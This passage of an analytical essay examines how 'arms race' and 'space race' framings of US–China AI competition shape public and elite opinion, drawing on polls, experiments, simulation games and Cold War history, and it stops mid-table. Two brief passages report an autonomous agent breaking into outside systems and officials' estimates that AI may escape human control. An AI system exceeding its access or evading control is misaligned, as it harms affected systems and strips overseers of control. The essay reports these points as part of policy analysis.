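Polls since 2025 have asked more directly about winning. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans to rate how important it was for their country to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 72% chose 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public regarded AI as a contest the country must win. RAND, a research institute, began the study on its own initiative and paid for it from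 operating income and donations.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. Only 43% said it was extremely or very important, while 34% said somewhat important and 22% said not too important or not at all important.

The two surveys probably found similar opinions. About 44% of RAND's respondents chose 9 or 10, close to the share in Pew's top group, and RAND's 72% is close to the 77% of Pew's respondents who thought leadership was at least somewhat important. RAND's "resounding yes" therefore depends on counting people who chose 6, one step above the midpoint, as believing in a race that America must win.

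RAND also found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND interprets this to mean that people want the US to lead largely because of the technology's promise, while their worry about China comes from their views of China. If so, a race frame appeals to two separate feelings, and speakers could stir up one without the other.

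Many Americans doubt that the United States leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called the two about equal, and a third were not sure. This complicates any question about "keeping" the lead, because someone who thinks China is already ahead may see no lead to keep, or may feel more urgency than someone who thinks the United States is ahead.

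### Questions that attach a price

RAND and Pew asked about leadership without mentioning trade-offs, much as Global Strategy Group let respondents endorse leadership in space without choosing a budget. Other pollsters have made respondents weigh the trade-offs. Those pollsters have different interests, which matters when comparing their results.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Neither of the questions below from these polls was about China.

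*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted in April 2026. A month earlier, Napolitan News Service (2026) paid the pollster Scott Rasmussen to survey 1,000 registered voters.

| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
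| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation | 78% for standards, 8% for no regulation |
| Swartz | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China become the leader | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict regulation, 23% not sure |

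Rules came out ahead in every poll, but by 71 points in the first and only 10 in the last. The mention of China may explain the difference. Voters can easily accept a delay if they hear only that rules slow things down, but hearing that China might take the lead gives them something definite to lose.

The polls differed in other ways too. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which makes them sound as if they already exist, while Rasmussen asked about "strict" ones. Rasmussen also asked which risk was bigger, and some people may fear both and still want regulation. His respondents could easily say they were unsure, and almost a quarter did. The first poll surveyed adults in 2025, and the last surveyed registered voters in 2026. As with the space polls, only randomly assigning respondents to the two wordings could show how much of the 61-point difference comes from mentioning China.

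Changing one option in a poll can greatly affect support for the other. The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters twice whether they would ban a local data centre, with the ban worded the same way each time. When the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, only 38% did. Debates about a race with China often present just two options, regulation or victory. A third option, such as rules that both countries accept, might draw support away from each of these.

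Across eight wordings, the institute found that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for testing the most capable models for national security. This is weak evidence that security language doesn't always make testing more popular, since the eight questions also proposed different kinds of oversight.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented 1,202 adults with five arguments for and five against requiring AI programs to pass tests before they could be used in decisions about loans, jobs or medical cover. The opposing arguments covered lost innovation, higher costs and government bias, and majorities found each of them at least somewhat convincing, yet 79% still supported the tests. Support for testing can therefore withstand ordinary objections, but respondents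 heard nothing about China at that stage, so the result does not show whether it would withstand the race argument.

The same survey presented a similar argument in a question about a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets without a human decision. The case against the treaty was that countries outside it, or cheating on it, would gain an advantage, and that America should not "tie our arm behind our back". It also held that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. Sixty percent found this case convincing, while 81% found the case for a ban convincing. Many people evidently found both convincing, so someone can find the race argument persuasive and still reject its conclusion.

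Comparing the popularity of separate statements gives weaker evidence. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported for the news site Semafor on a survey in which more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned the survey. A person can agree with all these statements, so their relative popularity does not show which one that person would give up.

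### Wanting the lead and the rules

In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Swartz concluded that voters care about both the lead and safety but put safety first when they have to choose.

In Pew's survey, 77% thought American leadership at least somewhat important, and in the Maryland survey, 79% supported testing before use. If both figures hold for the same public, at least 56% of Americans must hold both views, because the two percentages add up to 156%. This is only a rough guide, since the surveys were almost a year apart. The pattern by party is clearer. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54% against 34%), yet 84% of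 them supported the tests, compared with 81% of Democrats.

People can sensibly hold both views for several reasons. Some may think that safe products will sell better, so testing helps a country lead. Others may want a lead large enough to allow for precautions. Still others may like both ideas without having decided how much of one they would give up for the other. A forced choice only partly separates these groups. It shows which goal people rank higher when the two conflict, but it also presents the goals as conflicting, and the two sides in the policy debate disagree about whether they do.

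Respondents also risk nothing when they answer a forced-choice survey question. They accepted that China "might" gain a lead at some unstated time, but they saw no Chinese breakthrough or lost factory. Support for rules could fall after a real shock. Still, the polls show that mentioning China is not enough to produce a majority against regulation.

Focus groups give some idea of how people reconcile the two. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, because they saw the fear behind the race argument as a reason to include China in the rules. The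 groups were small and the project was meant to find messages that would build support for safeguards, so the results don't show how common this view is.

### The same choices in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of the problems of a single either-or question. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person was shown pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and chose one from each pair. The researchers varied three features randomly and independently: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

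Whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation mattered most. Proposals aimed at safety won about 12 percentage points more often, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety is real but much weaker than the 80% to 9% split in the Gallup poll. One reason is that a proposal to promote innovation was still a form of regulation, and people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale.

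Americans, Britons and Germans had the strongest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but not by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.072). People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where opinion also follows a country's competitive position. The pattern suggests that people in leading countries may be reluctant to share control even without hearing rhetoric about a race.

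The researchers asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Across the seven countries combined, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. If the arms race frame leads people to think of AI as a military technology, it might therefore raise support for an agreement, as the comparison with nuclear treaties would predict. This evidence is indirect because the proposals used no metaphor and mentioned no rival, and respondents did not have to weigh safety against falling behind.

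Political ideology made no difference to these choices, but people with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Most legislators and senior officials belong to that group, so polls of the whole public may overstate how much policymakers favour safety.

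## Do politicians and officials respond to such wording?

Almost everyone in the experiments and polls so far was an ordinary citizen. Legislators and officials could be harder to sway, because they know more about policy and constantly hear rival arguments, or easier, because the people they work with keep repeating the same phrases. Experiments on them are scarce because few will take part.

### Members of parliament and the 600 lives

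In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens of the same countries answered.

Programme A saves 200 of the 600 people for certain, and programme B, the gamble, saves 200 on average. That means 400 deaths under A and an average of 400 under B. The outcomes are the same whether they are described as lives saved or as deaths, so people should choose the same programme under both descriptions, whether or not they like to gamble with lives. The table, based on the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives the estimated share who chose the gamble.

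| Group | Told how many would be saved | Told how many would die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MPs (154) | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| All citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Belgian MPs (82) | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
| Canadian MPs (43) | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Israeli MPs (29) | 53% | 69% | 16 points |

The wording affected MPs about as much as it did citizens, and the four-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The Israeli result was not statistically significant, but 29 people are too few to show that Israeli politicians are different.

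The online appendix to *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) reprints the wording the MPs saw, which rounded the odds to 33% and 66%. On average, the gamble therefore saved 198 people in one version and killed 396 in the other. An MP who took these numbers literally could have switched programmes because of the rounding, but a difference of two to four lives can hardly explain a shift of 39 points. Some MPs imagined voting on the programmes as members of their own country's health committee, while others read about a disease in Germany. The committee role made no significant difference to how often MPs gambled.

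The effect also appears in the United States. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) reports that describing options as gains or losses changed the choices of 440 local politicians.

Sheffer and colleagues also asked MPs about a $500 million small-business loan programme that had failed to recover its costs. Officials wanted another $100 million to fix it, and 84% of 382 MPs agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among MPs to keep spending because of money already lost. If they are right, legislators may keep funding an AI programme long after the race that justified it has become less urgent. But MPs were no more willing to continue when the loan programme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million, so they may have liked lending to small businesses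 more than citizens did.

### Why the disease problem says little about metaphors

The disease problem is an example of equivalency framing, which presents the same facts in different words. The two metaphors instead suggest different facts, which an official may have good reasons to accept or reject. Someone who has read intelligence reports on Chinese AI has less need to infer those facts from a metaphor.

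The MPs had also never voted on the imaginary disease or heard from lobbyists about it, and their parties had no position on it. An American senator, by contrast, has probably made speeches about competition with China, so the senator's response to a metaphor will also depend on how well it fits what they have already said.

In the disease problem, people took more risks when they were choosing between losses. If that carries over to AI, officials should be more willing to gamble on an untested model when a speaker warns that America will lose its lead than when a speaker promises that America will gain one. But either metaphor can come with a warning or a promise, so the finding gives no reason to expect "arms race" to work differently from "space race".

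### How often elites and the public differ

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the effects of experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effects differed significantly between the two groups in 39 of 162 comparisons, and in 19, or about 12%, after he corrected for the number of tests. Kertzer concluded that elites and the public respond alike far more often than not.

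Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic pattern but found a problem with its interpretation. Most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and 30 elites. Two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike, so the similarity is weak evidence of how they compare when a message does affect them.

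Of the 30 treatments that affected elites, 19 had a significantly different effect on the public. That figure probably overstates the gap, because selecting the largest effects on elites includes some that were large by chance. In an analysis more useful for understanding metaphors, Guntermann and Lenz removed irrelevant treatments and merged similar ones, and found that elites and the public differed in 23% of comparisons. The share rose to 30% when they also left out well-known psychological biases, of which the disease problem is a textbook example. Elites may therefore resemble the public most closely on tasks that test these biases, which are the tasks least like a metaphor.

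Kertzer also compared the two groups' opinions on foreign policy and found them much closer once he adjusted for demographic differences. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people with more education and higher incomes have a weaker preference for AI safety over innovation. Officials may differ from voters on AI partly because of differences in education and income.

### Legislators' emails and Chinese collaborators

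*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff) describes the most direct experiment on legislators and AI, conducted in late 2021. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

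According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, compared with the background email. The competition and ethics versions did equally well. If legislators paid more attention to competition than to ethics, this experiment had a fair chance of detecting it.

The experiment doesn't show whether the emails would change votes. An aide may have clicked instead of the legislator, and people also click on arguments they dislike. The competition emails stressed economics more than weapons, and state legislators have little responsibility for relations with China. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had an AI bill to debate.

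*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that names the rival country. In it, 1,249 current and former American officials, think tank staff and international relations scholars judged a research proposal to the National Science Foundation from American applicants with a partner in either Germany or China. In both versions the proposal had passed peer review, and the work was unclassified and free of export controls. A separate sample of 7,154 scientists in the United States judged the same proposals.

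| Respondents and partner | Fund | Fund with conditions | Do not fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy community, Germany | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Policy community, China | 28% | 60% | 13% |
| Scientists, Germany | 48% | 51% | 2% |
| Scientists, China | 30% | 66% | 5% |

The 41-point gap in the policy community is far larger than any wording effect in the experiments on AI or climate change. But Furnas and colleagues varied which country respondents were asked about, not the description, and respondents had real reasons to treat an ally and a rival differently. The gap also persisted across batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science. If officials had mainly been worried about military uses, the gap should have shrunk for environmental science.

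These results suggest that an arms race frame may add little for officials who are already this wary of China, or that they may be unusually receptive to it. An experiment could test which is true by keeping the Chinese partner and varying only whether the text mentions a race. No published study appears to have done this with legislators, their staff or military officers, or to have compared "arms race" with "space race" among them.

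The result on conditions for funding is more encouraging for supporters of cooperation. Almost nine in ten members of the policy community would fund the Chinese project in some form. They expressed most of their reluctance by demanding safeguards, such as a partner without military ties, and an AI agreement with inspection would also offer safeguards.

### What security officials and foreign policy experts believed in 2026

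Surveys of officials' beliefs can't measure the effect of a frame, but they show which beliefs a speaker who uses one has to contend with. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners, 87% of whom were serving or had served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

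When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72% put misuse of AI by America's adversaries in their top three, more than chose any other threat. Yet they leaned towards caution when weighing the speed of AI development against safety, and they would not have made highly autonomous general-purpose systems a priority. Much of the public also fears a rival but supports restraint.

They also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only one in four put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Many must therefore think that AI could escape human control without causing a global catastrophe.

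Of the IST respondents who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk "at or above" the acceptable level. That includes anyone who estimated a 5% risk and would accept 5%, so the figure doesn't show that a majority thinks the risk is too high.

The sample may lean towards people worried about AI. Over 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and officials who think the subject is overblown had less reason to answer more than 70 questions about it. On the other hand, as Tkeshelashvili explains in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the survey ended in mid-July, just before the alarming news that an autonomous agent had broken into outside systems in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

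The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The experts considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. In their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal name no outside funder and report no question that asked the experts to weigh moving slowly against losing control.

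Of the experts, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. If the 54% are right, others will soon follow the first country to build it, and being first will matter much less. Three-quarters of the experts also expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments, which is easy to miss if one pictures a race between two countries.

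### Games in which everyone is told to race

Researchers come closer to observing decisions in simulation games. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China, that are all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

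Players usually raced. Teams playing companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Spying was widespread, and players repeatedly stole the files or algorithms behind a rival's AI. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, which broadly fits Katzke and Futerman's argument. Agreements were hard to reach and players often cheated on them, yet good outcomes almost always required cooperation.

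The 43 games can't show whether hearing that they are in a race leads people to neglect safety and attack each other, because every team was in one. The rules gave players rivals, scarce resources and a prize, which would encourage racing even if nobody used the word. No comparison group played by the same rules with a different description.

Such a comparison would be fairly cheap to run. Organisers could keep the teams, resources and rules the same, but tell half the groups that they are in an arms race and the other half that they are managing a shared technology. They could then compare how much each group spends on safety, how many agreements survive and how often teams attack. Until someone does this, Intelligence Rising provides better evidence about the effects of competitive incentives than about the effects of wording.

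The published lessons also rely on the memories of three facilitators, who answered structured questions after years of running the game. They are likely to remember a simulated war over Taiwan better than an uneventful negotiation. The players were also acting parts. Someone playing China's leader does what they think that leader would do, and the race stories they have read may strongly influence that guess.

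### Politicians choose frames as well as hear them

A correlation between politicians' talk of an AI arms race and their votes for military AI would not show that the phrase persuaded them. They may have chosen it to justify spending already planned, or rising Chinese capabilities may have led to both the talk and the votes.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used timing to investigate where Congress gets its frames. He collected tweets about AI from members of Congress and the public between 2017 and 2019, as well as New York Times articles. The share of congressional tweets about AI that mentioned geopolitical competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter.

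The public does not seem to have driven this rise. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI, Congress tweeted about AI roughly 22% more than normal. The increase for competition alone was under 4%, which could easily be due to chance. New York Times coverage also had no detectable effect on Congress's tweets about competition, and those tweets had no detectable effect on the public's. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts instead. The evidence is thin, since Congress posted only 187 tweets about competition in three years.

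Some people in Washington describe the choice of frame as deliberate. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) that the competition is real but that the race narrative is "used to unlock" other policies, such as pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on AI. If he is right, politicians use the frame to justify policies, and it may have no effect on the politicians themselves.

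The choice of wording may also be defensive. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 495 foreign policy professionals, mostly from think tanks, and interviewed 55. About 22% of those surveyed said they or their colleagues had felt pressure to express certain views on China, usually more hawkish ones. Interviewees described using the language of threat in their recommendations to make them more persuasive, which Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring".

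In an experiment within the survey, half the respondents had to enter their names at the start, while the others stayed anonymous. Overall, giving a name did not make people sound tougher on China. It did among those who reported pressure, but this group is small. The question about pressure also came at the end, so having to give a name could have affected who admitted to feeling it.

If mirroring is common, a frame can spread through a government without changing anyone's private views. A junior analyst who hears colleagues call AI an arms race cannot tell which of them believe it, and has a career reason to say it too.

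## Sputnik, the missile gap and American civilian science

The United States has declassified many memos, minutes and intelligence estimates from the early Cold War, so historians can compare what politicians said about a race with what they knew and what they spent. Outsiders can't read the equivalent documents from today's officials about an AI race.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a 184-pound metal sphere with a radio transmitter. Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month programme of international research, and Americans had assumed theirs would go up first.

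### One satellite, two readings

President Eisenhower's press secretary said Sputnik's launch was "of great scientific interest" and avoided questions about its military meaning. In this view, the United States had fallen behind in one field of research and lost some prestige. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority in the all-important missile field". He based this on the rocket, since one that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this view by telling the New York Times that if the Americans had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), they would have launched a satellite of their own.

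*Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 study of his presidency, explains why Khrushchev's inference was wrong. The US Army could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier with one of its rockets. Eisenhower had given the job to Vanguard, a new rocket with no military role, so that scientists could share the results and the missile programmes could continue undisturbed. The Soviets needed a very powerful rocket partly because they could not yet make small instruments or light alloys. Their warheads did not fit the nose cone, and their guidance systems were poor.

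Some politicians treated the space race as a kind of arms race. In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, said the race for space mattered more than the race for missiles, because the winners would have "total control over the earth". People who predict that the first country to build AGI will dominate permanently see AI development in much the same way.

Yanek Mieczkowski, a historian discussed in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, argues that politicians, journalists, the defence industry and scientists seeking grants produced most of the alarm over Sputnik, which historians had long described as a national panic. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson supports him. It found that about 40% of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, and 80% believed that their country was at least level with the Soviet Union or soon would be. Eisenhower's popularity fell from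 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the economy was weak and he had sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock. Robinson concluded that the decline began in the summer and that Sputnik did not deepen it.

If Mieczkowski and Robinson are right, Sputnik changed policy mainly through people in Washington, so the experiments on ordinary readers are a poor guide to how that happened.

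### Why a civilian agency got the space programme

Regardless of how he interpreted Sputnik in public, Eisenhower told Republican leaders in February 1958 that he preferred to leave the whole space programme in the Defense Department, because "our major interest in this for some years will be a defense one". He was thinking of spy satellites. When a senator suggested sending a probe to the Moon, he replied, "I'd rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon", referring to an army missile.

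President Eisenhower's science advisers persuaded him to support a separate space agency that would do mostly non-military work. In November 1957 he had appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his special assistant for science and technology, and had moved an existing advisory committee of scientists into the White House. Senators had proposed giving space to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department, but Killian and the committee preferred to build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian body that had studied flight since 1915 and was used to cooperating with the armed forces.

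Eisenhower approved the plan in March. Both chambers of Congress passed their bills within months, and on 29 July he signed the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, which created NASA.

Sputnik contributed to this outcome by giving scientists access to the president. Their argument then concerned what the agency would do and relied little on any metaphor. Military space work also continued, with the Defense Department putting its projects under its new Advanced Research Projects Agency and the air force still developing a reconnaissance satellite it had begun before Sputnik. The United States ended up with two space programmes, and the public mostly saw the civilian one.

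### A school bill with a defence title

The National Defense Education Act of 1958 is better evidence of how a label can affect policy. It funded student loans, graduate fellowships, language teaching, school counselling, and some teaching of science and mathematics. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, describes the act's origins in *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), a Senate Historical Office oral history interview.

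For years the Senate had passed bills to fund schools, and the House had killed them. Business groups feared federal control and higher taxes, and amendments against racial discrimination cost the bills southern votes. When Sputnik went up, McClure wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, that this was their chance. He also claimed to have invented the "God-awful title" of the National Defense Education Act, which he thought made little sense because education exists to develop the mind. "It was a horrible title, but it worked," he said. "How could you attack it?" If opponents complained of socialism, supporters could cite the testimony of Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb.

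Congress declared in the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* that the nation's security required it to develop young people's "mental resources and technical skills". The libertarian group FEE quotes senators on the act's "unbelievable remoteness from national defense considerations", and says Congress recognised the defence rationale as a "sales argument". Legislators who see through an argument and still vote for the bill have gained a reason they can give to voters, without changing their own minds about education.

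Comparing the Hill bill, which became the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), with a rival bill gives a rough test of whether the defence label helped. Davis (2011), who worked in Washington in the summer of 1958, recalls both bills in *The NDEA and American Education*, a review of a history by Wayne Urban. The rival bill, backed by the National Education Association, the main teachers' organisation, would have raised teachers' pay and built classrooms. It had no defence label and never reached the floor of either chamber. The Hill bill was also making little progress by late June. Around then, according to Davis, its sponsors added "National Defense" to the title, and by September it had passed.

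But the two bills differed in more than their names. Congress had funded loans and grants before, whereas it had never paid for teachers' salaries and school buildings in general. The House also met one of the main objections to the defence bill by replacing scholarships with loans. McClure recalled that once scholarships were dropped, the bill "swooped through". A former senator, Ralph Yarborough, told Davis that the title had been his idea, though people like to take credit for a successful phrase.

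A narrower education bill was probably coming anyway. Marion Folsom, Eisenhower's secretary of health, education and welfare, said that he and the president had decided before Sputnik to emphasise mathematics and science, because they expected Congress to reject money for classrooms. Carl Elliott, the bill's House sponsor, was first elected in 1948 and, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, had gone to Congress hoping to create student scholarships. The label most likely helped a modest bill pass in 1958 instead of some years later. There is little reason to think it could have saved the teachers' bill.

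The defence label brought a loyalty oath with it. Shortly before the committee reported the bill, a Republican aide proposed that anyone who received its money should swear one, and universities protested for years. McClure blamed the aide's ambition, but the oath would have looked more out of place in a bill that wasn't presented as a defence measure. The act also did little for science in schools. Davis agrees with Urban that it mattered most to universities, and that the famous new science courses of the period came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that funds much of American university research.

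### Science budgets before and after Sputnik

The growth of the National Science Foundation (NSF) is often credited to Sputnik, and the foundation's official history treats 1957 to 1968 as a golden age. The claim about Sputnik can be checked against the NSF's budget table. The fiscal year then ended on 30 June, so the 1957 figure predates Sputnik, and 1959 was the first full fiscal year after the launch.

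| Fiscal year | NSF budget, $ million | In 2008 dollars, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 16.0 | 102 |
| 1957 | 38.6 | 237 |
| 1958 | 49.5 | 295 |
| 1959 | 132.9 | 780 |
| 1968 | 500.3 | 2,486 |
| 1969 | 432.5 | 2,055 |

The National Science Foundation's budget grew 2.4-fold in 1957, before Sputnik's launch, and 2.7-fold in 1959. Congress was already expanding the foundation quickly, though from a tiny base. But the 1959 increase of $83 million was nearly four times the 1957 increase, and it is hard to imagine Congress approving it without the alarm over Sputnik.

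Much of the new money went to open research unconnected to space. Spending on basic research programmes rose from about $25 million in 1958 to almost $65 million in 1959, according to *Program Activities of the National Science Foundation*. Treating Sputnik as evidence of a lag in science therefore helped biologists and mathematicians as well as rocket engineers. If the government had seen only a lag in missiles, it would have had less reason to fund biology and mathematics.

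### The Moon decision and what the public thought of it

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. In May, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, concludes that the government made this decision for "hard-edged political reasons" connected with the Cold War, and that spaceflight was a substitute for direct military confrontation. Popular demand cannot explain the decision. Launius reports the 1969 poll below, and the other polls come from a history of public opinion on space in The New Atlantis.

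| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Should America "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26% yes, 66% "not too important" |
| 1965 | What should be the government's top three priorities? | 4% included reaching the Moon before Russia |
| 1967 | Is it important to try to get there before Russia? | 33% yes |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo, the Moon programme, worth its cost? | 53% yes |
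| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% yes, 56% no |

Launius found only one poll from the 1960s in which a majority thought Apollo was worth the money, and it was taken in July 1969, at the time of the first landing. Approval became more common long after Apollo had been paid for. *Would you go to the moon?* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that in April 2026, just after the launch of the crewed Moon mission Artemis II, 62% of Americans thought the benefits of sending people into space justified the costs.

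Poll results depended on the wording of the question in the 1960s, as they do now. In a May 1961 Gallup poll, the space programme was about twice as popular when the question left out the cost. The New Atlantis also tries to estimate how much the rivalry raised support by comparing two questions from Harris surveys. One asked whether the programme was worth $4 billion a year, and the other asked whether people would continue it if the Russians were not in space. Support was only slightly higher on the first question. However, only the first question mentioned the price, which should have lowered support, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the rivalry.

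The space race frame therefore seems to have influenced mainly leaders, while the public went along with them. Even Kennedy did not treat beating the Soviets as essential, since in 1963 he offered them a joint mission to the Moon.

### Money for one goal

NASA's budget, adjusted for inflation, grew from about $5 billion in 1958 to more than $67 billion at its mid-1960s peak (Seibert, 2025). Its share of federal spending peaked at roughly 4.4% in 1966, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA’s Budget Is Huge (When It’s Really Tiny)*.

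Relatively little of NASA's budget in the 1960s paid for science. According to The Planetary Society's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise and Fall) of Planetary Exploration Funding*, research on the planets received 32% of the space science budget from 1960 to 1969, but only 5% of NASA's total. This implies that all of space science received about 16% of the total. Some of the rest paid for things scientists could use, such as better rockets and robotic surveys of the Moon, but NASA set its priorities to meet the deadline for landing people there.

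Apollo did not necessarily take money from other research. The NSF's budget grew about tenfold in real terms between 1957 and 1968, so it expanded alongside Apollo. The two also shrank at around the same time. The NSF's budget fell 17% in real terms in 1969 and did not return to its 1968 level until 1985.

NASA's share of spending began to fall three years before the Moon landing, even before the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in January 1967. The NSF's cut took effect in a fiscal year that ended three weeks before the landing. These dates do not quite fit the common claim that America lost interest once it had won. One reason for the early decline is that spending on rockets and launch sites peaks years before the flight. Another is competition from the Vietnam War and from poverty in American cities, which Newsweek blamed at the time for the space programme's decline.

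Public opinion did not collapse either. Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans said the government was spending too much on space, and in 1973 the figure was 59%. Politicians' support changed, because they had backed Apollo without much public enthusiasm and had little reason to continue once the Soviet lead had gone. Scientists who accept money for a race should probably expect it to shrink when political leaders feel safely ahead, whether or not anyone has reached the goal.

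### A missile gap in America's favour

Treating Sputnik as a military threat led to different results. In November 1957 a government panel known as the Gaither Committee told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had probably passed the United States in developing ICBMs. He had appointed it that April to study fallout shelters, but it recommended much more, including raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The main measures would have cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The findings leaked within weeks, and Democrats began to speak of a "missile gap".

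The forecasts behind the claim varied widely, depending partly on who made them.

| Source and date | Period covered | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
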